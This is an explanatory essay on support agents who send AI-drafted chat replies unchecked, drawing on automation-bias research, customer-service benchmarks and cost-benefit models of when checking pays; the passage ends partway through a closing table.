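# Support agents who send AI-drafted replies without checking them

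## AI-drafted replies in live support and what it means to check one

Many companies that answer customers by live chat now give their support agents a drafting assistant, an AI system that proposes replies during the conversation. Only the agent sees the proposed reply. The agent can send it as it is, edit it, or ignore it and write a different one. An autonomous AI system answers the customer with no person in between. An agent who sends drafts without checking them makes the drafting assistant work more or less like an autonomous system, except that the customer still sees a human name at the top of the window.

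Vendors tell agents to check AI-drafted replies. Webex's *Respond with confidence using suggested responses*, a guide for agents who use Cisco's contact-centre software, instructs them to review every suggestion carefully before using it. Microsoft states that the output of Copilot, the assistant in its customer service product, is not intended for use without human review. These instructions don't show whether agents follow them, or whether they follow them less when more customers are waiting. The answer also depends on what counts as checking, which is less obvious than it sounds.

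### From the customer's message to the reply

When a shopper writes to a large online store about a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid, a chatbot may respond first and pass what it cannot settle to a human agent. This happens on Taobao, the Alibaba shopping platform whose support chats Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Generative AI in Action*. Taobao's agents see the message next to a sidebar with the customer's order history and a searchable library of stock replies and procedures.

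The drafting assistant starts from the text of the conversation. Some assistants offer suggestions unprompted, while Webex waits for the agent to click a button. The software identifies what the customer wants and then has to find the company's rules on it. AWS (2023) announced Amazon Q, the assistant in its contact-centre product, with the example of a customer who wants to change a car rental. The assistant detects this and drafts a reply on how the rental company's change fees apply to that customer. A language model cannot get those fees from its general training. Microsoft describes the usual remedy, called grounding. A search that matches by meaning retrieves company documents that seem relevant, and the system adds them to the model's input together with the conversation. The model then writes the reply word by word, picking a likely next word each time.

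A draft can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with how well the model writes. The search may return an article about a different situation, or the right article may be out of date. Microsoft warns about stale articles, saying that poor source documents make factually wrong replies more likely.

The finished draft appears in a panel. In Webex, a card shows the customer's latest question, the proposed text, the time, and a link to the source passage. The agent can send the text straight into the chat or edit it first. Alibaba's assistant also lets agents send a draft with one click. In Microsoft's version, a preview feature scheduled for removal in July 2025, agents could generate a draft with one click, and Microsoft made them responsible for reviewing and editing it.

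### A refund under the wrong rule

An invented case makes it easier to see what that responsibility involves. The kettle cost $42, and the assistant proposes this reply:

> I'm so sorry your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. I've looked at your order, and you're eligible for a full refund of $42. The money will be back on the card you paid with within five days, and you'll get a confirmation email.

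Suppose this is the store's policy for goods it sells itself. But the kettle came from an independent seller on the store's marketplace, where the customer must upload a photograph of the damage within 48 hours of delivery. The seller then has seven days to accept or contest the claim, and the customer gets no money before then. The five-day timeline is therefore wrong, and the refund may never come. The customer will probably find this out on the sixth day, when the refund is missing from their bank statement.

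Nothing in the draft gives the mistake away. It is polite and specific, and it reports a real policy accurately. To notice the problem and put it right, the agent would have to open:

- the order record, to see who sold the kettle and when it arrived;
- the policy article on marketplace orders, which is not the article that the assistant retrieved;
- the claim history, to see whether the customer has sent a photograph and whether the seller has replied;
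- the payment record, to see whether the customer paid by card at all.

The source link on the draft would not help the agent much. It leads to the passage the assistant used, so the agent can use it to catch a draft that misreports its source. This draft matches its source, but both describe a different kettle from the customer's.

Checking whether a draft is right takes time and effort. At a guessed ten seconds a screen, the four screens above take forty seconds to check, while sending the draft takes one click. Before drafting assistants, agents did most of this work without thinking of it as checking, because they had to look up what to say before they could write the reply. With a draft, they can reply without looking anything up. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, call this a shift from production to evaluation. They argue that evaluation can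 be more demanding, since people who did not produce a text have a weaker grasp of the situation behind it. Much of their evidence comes from programmers, one of whom complained that they didn't spot an error in generated code at once and understood the code less well than if they had written it. A support reply is far simpler than a program, but the kettle's seller is still the sort of fact that an agent picks up while writing an answer and misses while approving one.

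Newer assistants may avoid this mistake. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes AI systems that pull the order history, calculate the refund and start the return on the agent's behalf. An assistant with the order record in its input might identify the seller. If it doesn't, it can do more damage than an assistant that only drafts replies, because the agent who approves its work may also be approving a transaction.

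### What makes a period busy

Four things can put an agent under pressure, and they can change independently. The most obvious is queue length, the number of customers waiting for an answer. Next is concurrency, the number of chats one agent handles at the same time. Ni and colleagues report that agents on Taobao had an average of 2.68 chats open when a new one started. The average chat lasted 466 seconds, and the agent was busy in another chat for 181 of them. Agents sent about twelve messages per chat, which leaves about 24 seconds for each message, including typing and waiting for the customer to answer. Agents can't fit a forty-second check into that time for every message, but they don't need to, because most messages are greetings, questions and thanks, and only a few promise anything.

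The other two pressures come from the employer. A handling-time target sets how long a chat should take on average, so every look-up worsens the agent's average. Pay per chat, where an employer uses it, goes further because the agent earns less by taking time to look things up. Either can make an agent hurry even when nobody is waiting. Conversely, an agent may hardly feel a long queue if they are paid hourly, cannot see the queue, and use software that caps the number of open chats. To interpret evidence that agents check less "when busy", a reader therefore needs to know which of these pressures the study measured.

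### Terms from the cockpit

The term for this kind of mistake, automation bias, comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how human judgement changes when computers take over parts of flying, such as planning routes and detecting faults. With colleagues, they put "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays, through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract from the same line of research, adds that such aids often lead even very experienced decision makers to bypass their usual habits.

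This definition is based on errors. In support work, it is more useful to define automation bias as the tendency behind them, which is to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. An agent who sends fifty unchecked drafts that all happen to be right has made no error, but still has the tendency and would send the fifty-first unchecked even if it were wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also defines automation bias as a tendency, in its case to rely too much on an automated system.

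Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. In one of the report's experiments, students tracked a moving target on a screen while watching gauges and a map, and a fallible monitoring aid told them when to respond. Skitka scored a commission error when a student obeyed an announcement that the gauges contradicted, and an omission error when a gauge went into the red, the aid gave no alert and the student did nothing.

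An agent who sends the kettle draft makes a commission error by promising money in five days. The agent probably also makes an omission error, because the draft does not mention the photograph, and the customer may miss the 48-hour limit as a result.

Skitka describes two ways to make a commission error. The person may never consult the other information, or may see that it contradicts the aid and follow the aid anyway. Supervisors should care which one occurred because the remedies differ. An agent who never opened the order record needs the seller's name placed where it is hard to miss, but a more prominent label might not help an agent who saw the name and trusted the draft anyway.

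Checking is also harder in support work than in the cockpit studies, which affects any finding borrowed from them. The students in Skitka's experiment could check by glancing at gauges on the same screen, and the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right. A support agent has to find the order record, then work out which policy governs it, and may not know that there is a second policy to look for.

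Complacency, the last of the borrowed terms, means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so skipping a check does not by itself prove complacency. Suppose one draft in 500 contains a false promise and each check takes forty seconds. Agents who check every draft then spend about five and a half hours for each error they catch, and a sensible manager might well decide that is too long if the typical error is small. If one draft in twenty contains a false promise, catching each one takes about thirteen minutes, and an agent who still sends every draft unchecked is complacent.

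### Unedited and unchecked

An unedited reply is an AI draft that the agent sent word for word, and companies can easily count these. An unchecked reply is one that the agent sent without comparing it with the customer's case and the policy that applies. An agent can check a draft and send it unedited, or edit a draft without checking it, so people are wrong to treat the two as the same, as they often do.

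A good draft needs no edits, so an agent may check a reply thoroughly and still send it unchanged. If the store itself had sold the kettle, for example, an agent could have opened the order, confirmed the seller and sent the draft as it was. An agent can also edit a reply without checking it, by adding the customer's name and cutting the "so" before "sorry" but leaving the refund in place. Ni and colleagues call the use of a suggestion in a chat adherence, which is complete if the agent sends the suggestion unmodified and partial if the agent edits it first. Adherence measures only whether the text was changed, so a high rate of complete adherence could mean careless agents or excellent drafts. The share of unedited replies sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unchecked ones.

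Asking agents whether they checked is not a reliable way to find out. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that were absent. An agent who has handled two hundred refunds could just as sincerely remember checking an order they never looked at. A log of the screens the agent opened between the draft's arrival and the click on "send" would be better evidence, though it would show only that the record was on the screen.

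### The reading-time test

Timing is a cruder check that needs only two timestamps. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At those speeds, an average reader needs about 15 seconds for the 60-word kettle draft, a fast reader 12 and a slow reader 21.

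Suppose the agent sends the draft four seconds after it appears. Reading all of it in that time would take a speed of 900 words a minute, three times the top of Brysbaert's normal range. At the average speed, the agent would read sixteen words, enough to reach "I've looked at your order" but not the refund, the card or the five days. It is fair to conclude that the agent did not read the whole draft.

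This conclusion is limited because people can scan a text for particular words much faster than they can read it. Simkute and colleagues describe programmers who handle large numbers of code suggestions by scanning for familiar keywords. An agent could pick out "refund", "card" and "five days" in a few seconds, particularly if the assistant words every refund reply the same way. The threshold also needs adjusting for people who read English as a second language, who are slower, and for other languages, which need more or fewer words for the same message. Brysbaert's averages come from reading studies, not live chat, so a borderline time of ten or eleven seconds proves little.

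Long intervals are even weaker evidence of whether an agent read the draft. An agent with three chats open may leave a draft on the screen for a minute while typing to someone else, then come back and send it unread. The test can identify some drafts that an agent cannot have read in full, but it cannot show that an agent read any of the others.

An agent could read the sixty-word kettle draft twice, with full attention, and still find nothing wrong, because the fact that makes it false is in the order record.

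## What drafting models get wrong: tests of context and policy

The importance of checking drafts depends on how often they are wrong and whether an agent could tell from the draft alone.

### Five ways a draft can fail

The kettle draft took a real refund rule and applied it to the wrong kind of order. Drafts can fail in other ways too, and each calls for a different check. Here are five, with invented examples from the same store:

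| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the model cannot see | The draft offers a replacement, but a colleague already sent one after a phone call | The notes on the call |
| Outdated policy text | The draft allows 30 days for returns, but the store cut this to 14 last week | The current policy |
| A rule applied to the wrong case | The draft promises a marketplace buyer the refund that the store gives on its own goods | The order record and the marketplace policy |
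| A promise the agent may not make | The draft waives a fee that only a supervisor can waive | The limits on the agent's authority |
| A missing question | A customer with two open orders asks about "my parcel", and the draft picks one | The list of open orders, or the customer |

An agent can sometimes spot a missing question from the conversation alone. To spot the other failures, the agent usually has to know or look up something that is not in the chat.

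Some of the most detailed evidence on real drafts comes from hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two physicians review 201 drafts at a large academic medical centre in Ohio. About 73% had at least one fault of tone or substance. Among the replies to general messages, the physicians found 56 drafts that gave unsuitable information. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know, 21 were inaccurate about how the clinic works, and 11 were simply wrong. Some drafts had more than one of these faults. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got a draft about donating blood. Another draft agreed to a patient's request for a blood test, although a doctor would have needed to know more first.

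The drafts came from GPT-3.5 in a pilot that ended in April 2024, so we can't use the 73% to judge current models. The model was also given little of the patient's record, and for general messages it got no clinical notes or medication list. The reviewers saw no more than the model was given, so they couldn't tell if a draft contradicted the notes, and the study could not detect errors like the one in the kettle example.

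At Stanford, a physician with access to the available record found errors in 57 of 100 drafts, as Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. The researchers deliberately included extra drafts that an automated checker had flagged, so this isn't a typical error rate.

### A simulated customer and a written policy

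The best-known customer service tests are the tau-bench family. They test autonomous AI systems that can change the company's records as well as reply to customers. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants and knows. The system under test gets a policy in ordinary prose and tools, which are functions for looking up or changing records in a mock database.

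In some of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the system must refuse a request that the policy forbids, and in the rest it must carry out the request correctly, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, so a refund to the wrong card fails. For airline and retail tasks, the test also checks whether the system told the customer everything essential, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains.

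A system can break a rule and still reach the right final state. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of a system that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, and scores the process separately for this reason.

The original tests supply the system with its policy. At a real support desk, somebody has to find the right articles among hundreds. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank with 698 documents, of which a task requires about 19 on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the system to cancel it instead.

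The researchers also used language models to sort the failed conversations by cause. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For instance, when a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, the system assumes they mean credit cards. About 14.5% came from misjudging how products and rules interact. In another 4%, the system accepted a customer's claim that it could have checked. One simulated customer says the bank has approved all their disputes, and many systems pay out the credits even though the record shows a dispute still under review.

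This test hardly covers outdated policy text. Shi and colleagues generated their documents from a single structured database to keep them consistent with one another, whereas real companies' help articles are not guaranteed to be consistent.

### Scores in 2026

For *J-tau* (October 2026), Yano, Hirako and colleagues translated the tests into Japanese and also reran the English versions. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87.3% of airline attempts, 81.3% of retail and 85.1% of telecom. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tested only in Japanese, had the best overall score in that language, completing 90.7% of airline attempts, 84.5% of retail and 99.4% of telecom.

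Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some of these, the simulated customer doesn't know which payment card to use and the answer key accepts only one, so the system has to guess. Their figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of its 150 airline attempts in English, and that 13 of those failures were on six faulty tasks. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, it succeeded 95.1% of the time. But it succeeded on only 82.5% of attempts at the sound retail tasks, so most of the retail failures look genuine.

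Older scores deserve even more caution. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the first airline version's 50 tasks. The scoring also left out attempts in which the system repeatedly returned nothing. When Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, one small model's airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

The banking tasks are much harder because the policy is long and its rules interact. In March 2026 the best system completed 25.5% of them. Even when systems had exactly the right documents in their input, the best score was only 39.7%, so better search would not have been enough. Scores have since about doubled, but the leading systems still fail about half the time. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

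### Getting it right every time

A support desk gets the same question over and over, so an average success rate leaves something out. The tau-bench tests therefore report pass^k, the probability that a system completes a task in all *k* independent tries. If the chance of success on each try is *p*, then

pass^k = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^k.

With a 90% chance per try, the chance of eight successes in eight tries is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Suppose eight customers write in with the same damaged kettle. A system that is right 90% of the time will more likely than not give at least one of them a wrong answer. (The similar-looking pass@k is far more lenient, as it requires only one success in *k* tries.)

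This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Pass^k is the average of *p*^k over all tasks in the test, so it depends heavily on how failures are spread across them. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues gave 18 models twenty tries at each of 507 service tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all twenty times. It evidently handles nearly half of the tasks very reliably, and its failures are concentrated in the rest. Kimi-K3 fell much further, from 57.4% to 17.6%, so its failures are spread across more of the tasks.

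If failures cluster in certain kinds of cases, agents might learn which ones to check, but until they do, customers will keep getting the same wrong answer. If failures are scattered, an agent who finds a refund draft correct in the morning has learned little about the draft for an identical case in the afternoon.

### What clinicians ask and drafts do not

Unlike the tau-bench tests, a Dartmouth study looks at drafts meant for a human to review. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues presented *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* on July 7, 2026, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started from 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians on a hospital's messaging portal, and used about 144,000 of these to train models. The evaluation covered 700 messages, 600 real and 100 semi-synthetic. The researchers compared the drafts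 with replies that clinicians had written without them, and no clinician edited the drafts in a live inbox.

A language model trained for the task checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have had to add, and unmatched content in the draft counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the two into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing the draft would save. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, scored 0.26 on the semi-synthetic messages.

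Even a reply written by a clinician scored only 0.24 when used as a draft for another clinician. Competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, and a low score mostly reflects this rather than errors in three-quarters of the draft.

The comparison of what each reply contained is more useful for finding errors. These are the shares of replies with each kind of content, for clinicians and for three small models that had no special instructions or training:

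| Content | Clinicians | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The drafts gave answers where clinicians often asked questions first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft told her that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

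The gap may be somewhat smaller in ordinary practice, because for two of the three sets of messages the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies and had the list of themes to guide them. The gap is also partly due to the models' instructions. When the researchers added a short explanation of the themes to the models' input, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. A company whose drafting assistant never asks which order the customer means could try adding a similar explanation.

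### Errors that read well

Hesitant or muddled wording in a person's reply can be a sign that they don't know the answer. A language model's drafts don't give this warning, because the model can explain the wrong refund rule as smoothly as the right one.

Even a reviewer that never gets tired can miss policy violations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a language model to judge 2,160 simulated airline and retail episodes. In eleven of them, the system under test made a database change that the policy forbade. The judge passed ten or eleven of these, depending on what information it had, and giving it the policy document did not solve the problem. A stronger judge still passed six. A simple rule comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all eleven. Eleven cases are few, and a human agent might have done better than the judge, but the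 judge had no queue, so its misses can't be explained by hurry.

The Stanford drafts showed a similar pattern. Compared with the physician, Chen and colleagues' basic automated checker overcounted drafts with communication faults (37 of the 100, versus 16) and undercounted those with faults in clinical reasoning (43 versus 54).

Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice because the obvious blunders are likely to disappear first. One of the weakest models that Yano and colleagues tested sometimes switched from Japanese to another language halfway through a conversation, which any agent would notice immediately. Strong models' failures can look much more like successes. Li and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, but not the changes the task required.

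Still, none of these studies tested whether human agents miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. They could miss a smaller share if a stronger model's drafts more often include a note that a fact is missing. In separate laboratory research, psychologists have studied how people respond when errors become rare.

### From autonomous systems to drafts

The benchmark scores don't translate directly into an error rate for drafts. In one respect they make drafts look less reliable than they are, because an autonomous system has to get a whole conversation right, often with several changes to the records, while a draft is a single message. If a conversation contains five messages that matter and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes about 90% of conversations without a mistake. The tasks are also harder than most support work.

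In other respects the scores overstate how well drafting assistants would do. The systems under test can look up the customer's records, which some drafting assistants cannot do. They can also reason at length before answering, whereas an agent in a live chat can't wait long for a draft. With the right bank documents supplied, GPT-5.2 completed 32.7% of tasks when it reasoned at length and 15.7% when it did not reason. The simulated customers are also easy to deal with. Li and colleagues' customers cooperate and never change their minds about what they want, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't send the ambiguous and ungrammatical messages that real people do.

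These tests differ most from drafting in what they count as a failure. They mainly check the database, but a draft doesn't change the database and can still do harm by what it promises the customer. Li and colleagues check the wording of the final reply in only 30 of their 507 tasks. In the others, a system could tell a customer that the money will arrive in five days and still pass, as long as it left the records correct.

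A company that wants to know how often its drafts contain false promises has to check a random sample against the order records and current policy. If it checks 300 drafts and finds no false promises, the true rate is probably below 1%. A desk that sends 10,000 drafts a day could still be sending almost 100 with false promises.

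## Theories of why people stop checking, and what a busy queue should do

More of those false promises reach customers when agents check less often, and researchers explain lapses in checking in quite different ways. Psychologists mostly point to attention, which runs short when a person has too much to do at once. Others treat checking as a choice that people make when it seems worth the time. Management researchers have studied what happens to a whole workplace when its staff hurry for long enough. Each theory gives a reason to expect less checking in busy periods, although the theories differ on which kind of busyness matters. There is also a decent argument that busy agents will stop using the drafts instead.

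### Competition for attention

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately. Work on complacency dealt mainly with people monitoring automatic systems, and work on automation bias with people taking advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People can attend to only so much, and they easily neglect a task that a machine seems to be handling or information that could contradict the machine's advice.

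The review found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. An agent with three open chats is in this position when two customers need replies that the agent has to type and the third chat has a finished draft. The agent's attention goes to the typing because those replies won't get written otherwise, while the draft needs only a click.

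On this account, an agent can skip the check without deciding to. They might even open the kettle's order record but not take in the seller's name, because they are still composing a reply to someone else.

Experience may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency among experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Their model also includes a feedback loop in which people grow more careless as long as their neglect has no visible consequences. Simkute and colleagues describe a second loop, caused by workload, in which the effort of correcting one error leaves less attention for catching the next. They also cite a spacecraft simulator study in which operators missed failures because they followed recommendations they had not properly assessed.

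If agents stop checking because their attention is divided, the number of chats they handle at once should matter more than the length of the queue. An agent limited to two open chats has the same number of competing tasks whether five or fifty customers are waiting, unless seeing the queue distracts them. Laboratory experiments can test whether divided attention reduces checking by giving people extra tasks while they use an automated aid.

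### Whether a check is worth the time

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people choose whether to rely on AI advice, rather than following it uncritically by default. Drawing on behavioural economics, it suggests that they weigh the effort and benefits of doing a task alone, checking the AI's answer, or relying on it. This could explain why earlier studies often found that adding explanations to AI advice did not reduce over-reliance. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the advice itself gives people no new reason to check.

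For a single draft, the trade-off comes down to one inequality. A check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the draft is wrong, *d* is the probability that a check finds the error, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of the time the check takes.

Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and a check of only the order record and the marketplace policy takes 20 seconds and reveals 70% of the errors. If a missed error takes up five minutes of the agent's time on average, perhaps because some angry customers come back to the same person, a check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.7 × 300 = 10.5 seconds. That is about half the time the check takes, so the agent saves time by sending the draft unchecked.

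The firm and the customer lose more from a missed error. If they lose 30 minutes between them, the expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.7 × 1,800 = 63 seconds, well above the *c* of 20, so the check is clearly worthwhile. When there is a queue, each second spent checking also delays the people waiting. If this makes each second count four times as much, *c* rises to 80, which exceeds 63, so sending the draft unchecked is better even by the firm's calculation.

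Rearranging the formula gives the error rate above which a check pays, *c* / (*d* × *L*):

| Whose loss counts | Quiet period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's (5 minutes) | 9.5% | 38% |
| The firm's and customer's (30 minutes) | 1.6% | 6.3% |

The bottom row shows that a busy queue doesn't justify sending every draft unchecked. If 10% of refund drafts are wrong but only 2% of drafts about opening hours are, the firm should still want agents to check the refund drafts during a rush. The first column shows that the firm's and the agent's interests can conflict regardless of the queue. When between 1.6% and 9.5% of drafts are wrong, the firm wants agents to check them, but agents have no selfish reason to do so.

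The agent's figure of 38% also assumes that the agent feels the full burden of the queue, and not every agent does. The cost-benefit account therefore points to whatever gives agents a personal reason to save time, such as a handling-time target or pay per chat, whereas attention theory points to handling several chats at once.

### When the worker's interests differ from the firm's

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and use the result unchecked, or give it to the system and check the result. The worker and the institution both want the task to succeed, but in the paper's main illustration, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution also gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker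 gives it. A worker who does what is best for themselves can then leave the institution worse off than it was without the AI system, even if the worker judges the system's accuracy perfectly.

The model also predicts that a small change in a worker's abilities can abruptly switch them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, because the AI system is either worth using for a given kind of task or it isn't. In practice the change would probably be less abrupt, because a support desk's cases vary in difficulty. When Huang and colleagues let difficulty vary, the boundaries became smoother.

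One extension limits the worker's time, much as a busy queue does. Some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer have time to. If they are also poor at spotting errors, they hand it to the AI system without checking the result, because they have no alternative left.

In the model, workers who are weak at checking may be tempted to stop working by hand as the AI becomes more accurate, before it is good enough to replace them. This suggests that a more accurate drafting assistant could make some support agents' replies worse, although the paper derives the result from assumptions and does not observe it in a workplace.

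### How long to check

The formula treats a check as all or nothing, but an agent can also look more briefly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each further second has the same chance of finding an error that is there and still undiscovered. The probability of finding it within *t* seconds is then

*d* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time needed to find an error. A 20-second check that finds 70% of errors implies a *k* of about 16.6 seconds.

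With the firm's figures, and ignoring the time needed to correct an error, the best length for a check in a quiet period is about 28 seconds. When time is four times as valuable, the best length drops to about five seconds. A check that short would find only 26% of the errors, but its expected benefit of about 24 seconds is still slightly more than the 20 seconds that the check now counts as. The earlier calculation favoured sending the draft unchecked only because the alternative was a full 20-second check.

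That result depends on the first five seconds being useful. If the order page takes four seconds to load, the first five are nearly worthless, and the choice is again close to all or nothing. Lijo notes that the exact formulas do not hold for other relationships between time and detection.

The search model predicts that an agent who perfectly weighs time against errors will check until the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another second. In the example, this leaves errors in about 0.9% of sent replies in a quiet period and 3.7% in the busy one, so errors rise about fourfold when the agent's time becomes four times as valuable. If the AI drafts became more accurate, the agent would at first spend less time checking and let through the same share of errors. Better drafts would reduce the errors that reach customers only once checking was no longer worth the time.

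### Where the formula falls short

The busy-period sum should account for when the loss occurs. It multiplies the time spent checking by four but leaves the loss at 30 minutes, which is right only if the consequences arrive after the rush. The kettle customer comes back on the sixth day, so if a holiday rush lasts two weeks, that return visit also takes up an agent's time while other people wait. If ten of the 30 lost minutes are agents' time, they count as 40 after the same multiplication, and the total loss becomes 60 minutes. The expected benefit of a check then rises to 126 seconds, more than the 80 seconds counted for doing it, so checking is worthwhile again.

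Counting everything in minutes also hides who loses what. A customer who misses the 48-hour deadline for uploading a photograph may lose $42, and no amount of time saved by the agent compensates the customer for that.

A more serious problem is that agents don't know *p*. They have to estimate it from experience, and the less they check, the worse their evidence becomes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its answers. When they use answers without verifying them, they get a noisier and overly optimistic impression. Support agents can be misled in the same way, because they may not see the results of their mistakes. For example, a customer might thank an agent for a promised refund, and a colleague might handle the complaint six days later.

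This could trap even a conscientious agent who counts the firm's and the customer's losses as their own. If a few smooth weeks lower the agent's estimate of the error rate from 5% to 1%, the expected benefit of a check falls from 63 seconds to 12.6, so a 20-second check no longer seems worthwhile, even in a quiet period. Once the agent stops checking, they lose the best chance of learning that the estimate is wrong.

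Lijo calls the result of such over-trust "faster and worse", and tested it on an AI reviewer that compared drafts of short financial briefs with company filings. When told the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point. When the prompt understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. However, the reviewer's instructions stated the costs, which support agents aren't given. The experiment therefore shows that the theory can describe an AI reviewer, but not whether it describes people.

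The cost-benefit account assumes that agents respond to costs and stakes roughly as if they had calculated the probabilities, not that they actually do so. It predicts that agents will check refunds and skip routine messages, whereas attention theory predicts that overloaded agents will miss errors in refunds too. The difference may be hard to see in practice, since a large sum of money also attracts attention.

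### How a rush can become the normal pace

Neither theory explains why agents might keep skipping checks after the queue clears, when they have more time and attention to spare. Oliva and Sterman offer a reason in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (2001). They argue that features of service work combine with ordinary management practices to push service providers towards delivering less, in a vicious cycle of falling standards. One of these features is intangibility, which makes the care someone takes with a customer harder to measure than a fault in a factory part.

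One study built a formal model and fitted it to a lending centre at a British bank, using statistical estimates, interviews, observations and archival records. When work piles up, staff can work longer or spend less time on each order. If they spend less time, the shorter time gradually becomes the standard, and management then plans staffing around it. In the model, a temporary shortage of capacity can therefore lower the standard of service permanently.

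For example, suppose a support desk receives 60 chats an hour and each agent handles one at a time. If a chat takes eight minutes, including a minute to check the AI's draft, the desk needs eight agents. During a two-month rush, the agents skip the checks and chats take seven minutes. The manager sees a productivity gain, makes seven minutes the new target and doesn't replace the next agent who leaves. The remaining seven agents can handle 60 chats an hour at that pace, so the figures look fine, but they no longer have time to check drafts. An agent who starts checking again misses the target and creates a queue.

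Errors are slow to appear in the manager's figures. The dashboard shows handling time every day, but the kettle customer returns days later and may be counted as a new chat. These returns also lengthen the queue, which adds to the pressure that led agents to skip checks.

A drafting assistant could make this worse, because agents can save time by sending drafts unchecked. That is an extrapolation, as the bank's staff processed loans without AI drafts. The evidence also comes from one organisation, and a manager who audits a sample of replies might notice the decline in time to correct it. Still, if the theory is right and standards have already fallen, agents may check just as little in quiet hours as in busy ones, and a comparison of the two would miss the problem.

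### Why busy agents might ignore the drafts

All of this assumes that a draft saves time. In their main illustration, Huang and colleagues assume that using the AI system takes no effort apart from checking. For a support agent, it often takes some. An average reader needs about 15 seconds to read the 60-word kettle draft, and then has to decide whether it is good enough. An experienced agent already knows how to ask for a photograph of the damage, and may have a stock reply for it one click away. If reading the draft takes longer than sending the familiar reply, a busy agent has good reason to ignore the draft.

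Research on other automated tools makes this plausible. Simkute and colleagues describe physicians who had to adjust a monitoring display to fit the way they worked. This added work, so they avoided the system when they were busy. Experienced programmers learned to dismiss long code suggestions, and some writers typed faster to keep distracting suggestions from appearing. None of these people were answering customers, but a draft that pops up while an agent is halfway through a sentence is a similar interruption.

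The argument applies only to agents who would read the draft. Sending it unread is about as quick as sending a stock reply and much quicker than typing a new one. In a busy period, careful agents could therefore go back to their own replies while careless ones send more drafts unread. The desk's overall use of drafts might not change, even if a larger share of the drafts it sent went out unchecked.

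### What to look for when the queue grows

For a busy period, the theories predict roughly the following:

| Theory | Use of drafts | Editing | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No clear prediction | Fewer corrections | More when many chats are open, even in high-stakes cases |
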